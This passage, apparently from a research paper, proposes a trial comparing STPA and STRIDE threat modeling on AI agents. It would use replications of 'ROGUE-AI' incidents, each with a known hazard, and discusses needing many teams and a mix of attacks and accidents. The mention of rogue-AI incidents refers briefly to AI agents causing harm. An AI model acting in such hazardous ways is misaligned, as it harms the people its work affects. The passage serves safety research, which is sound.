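None of these trials compares STPA with threat modeling on the same AI agent. The ROGUE-AI replications would be a good starting point for such a comparison because each has a known hazard and a software check for harm. Researchers could give the designs to groups of analysts who hadn't heard of the incidents. Some groups would use STRIDE, some STPA, and some no formal method. The researchers could then count how many groups described the hazard specifically enough for an engineer to remove it.

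The test would need both attacks and accidents, since a set of only one kind would favor one of the methods. It would also need many teams. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, the best STRIDE team found 96% of the threats it should have and the worst found 13%, so the results of a trial with one team per method might mostly reflect who was on each team.
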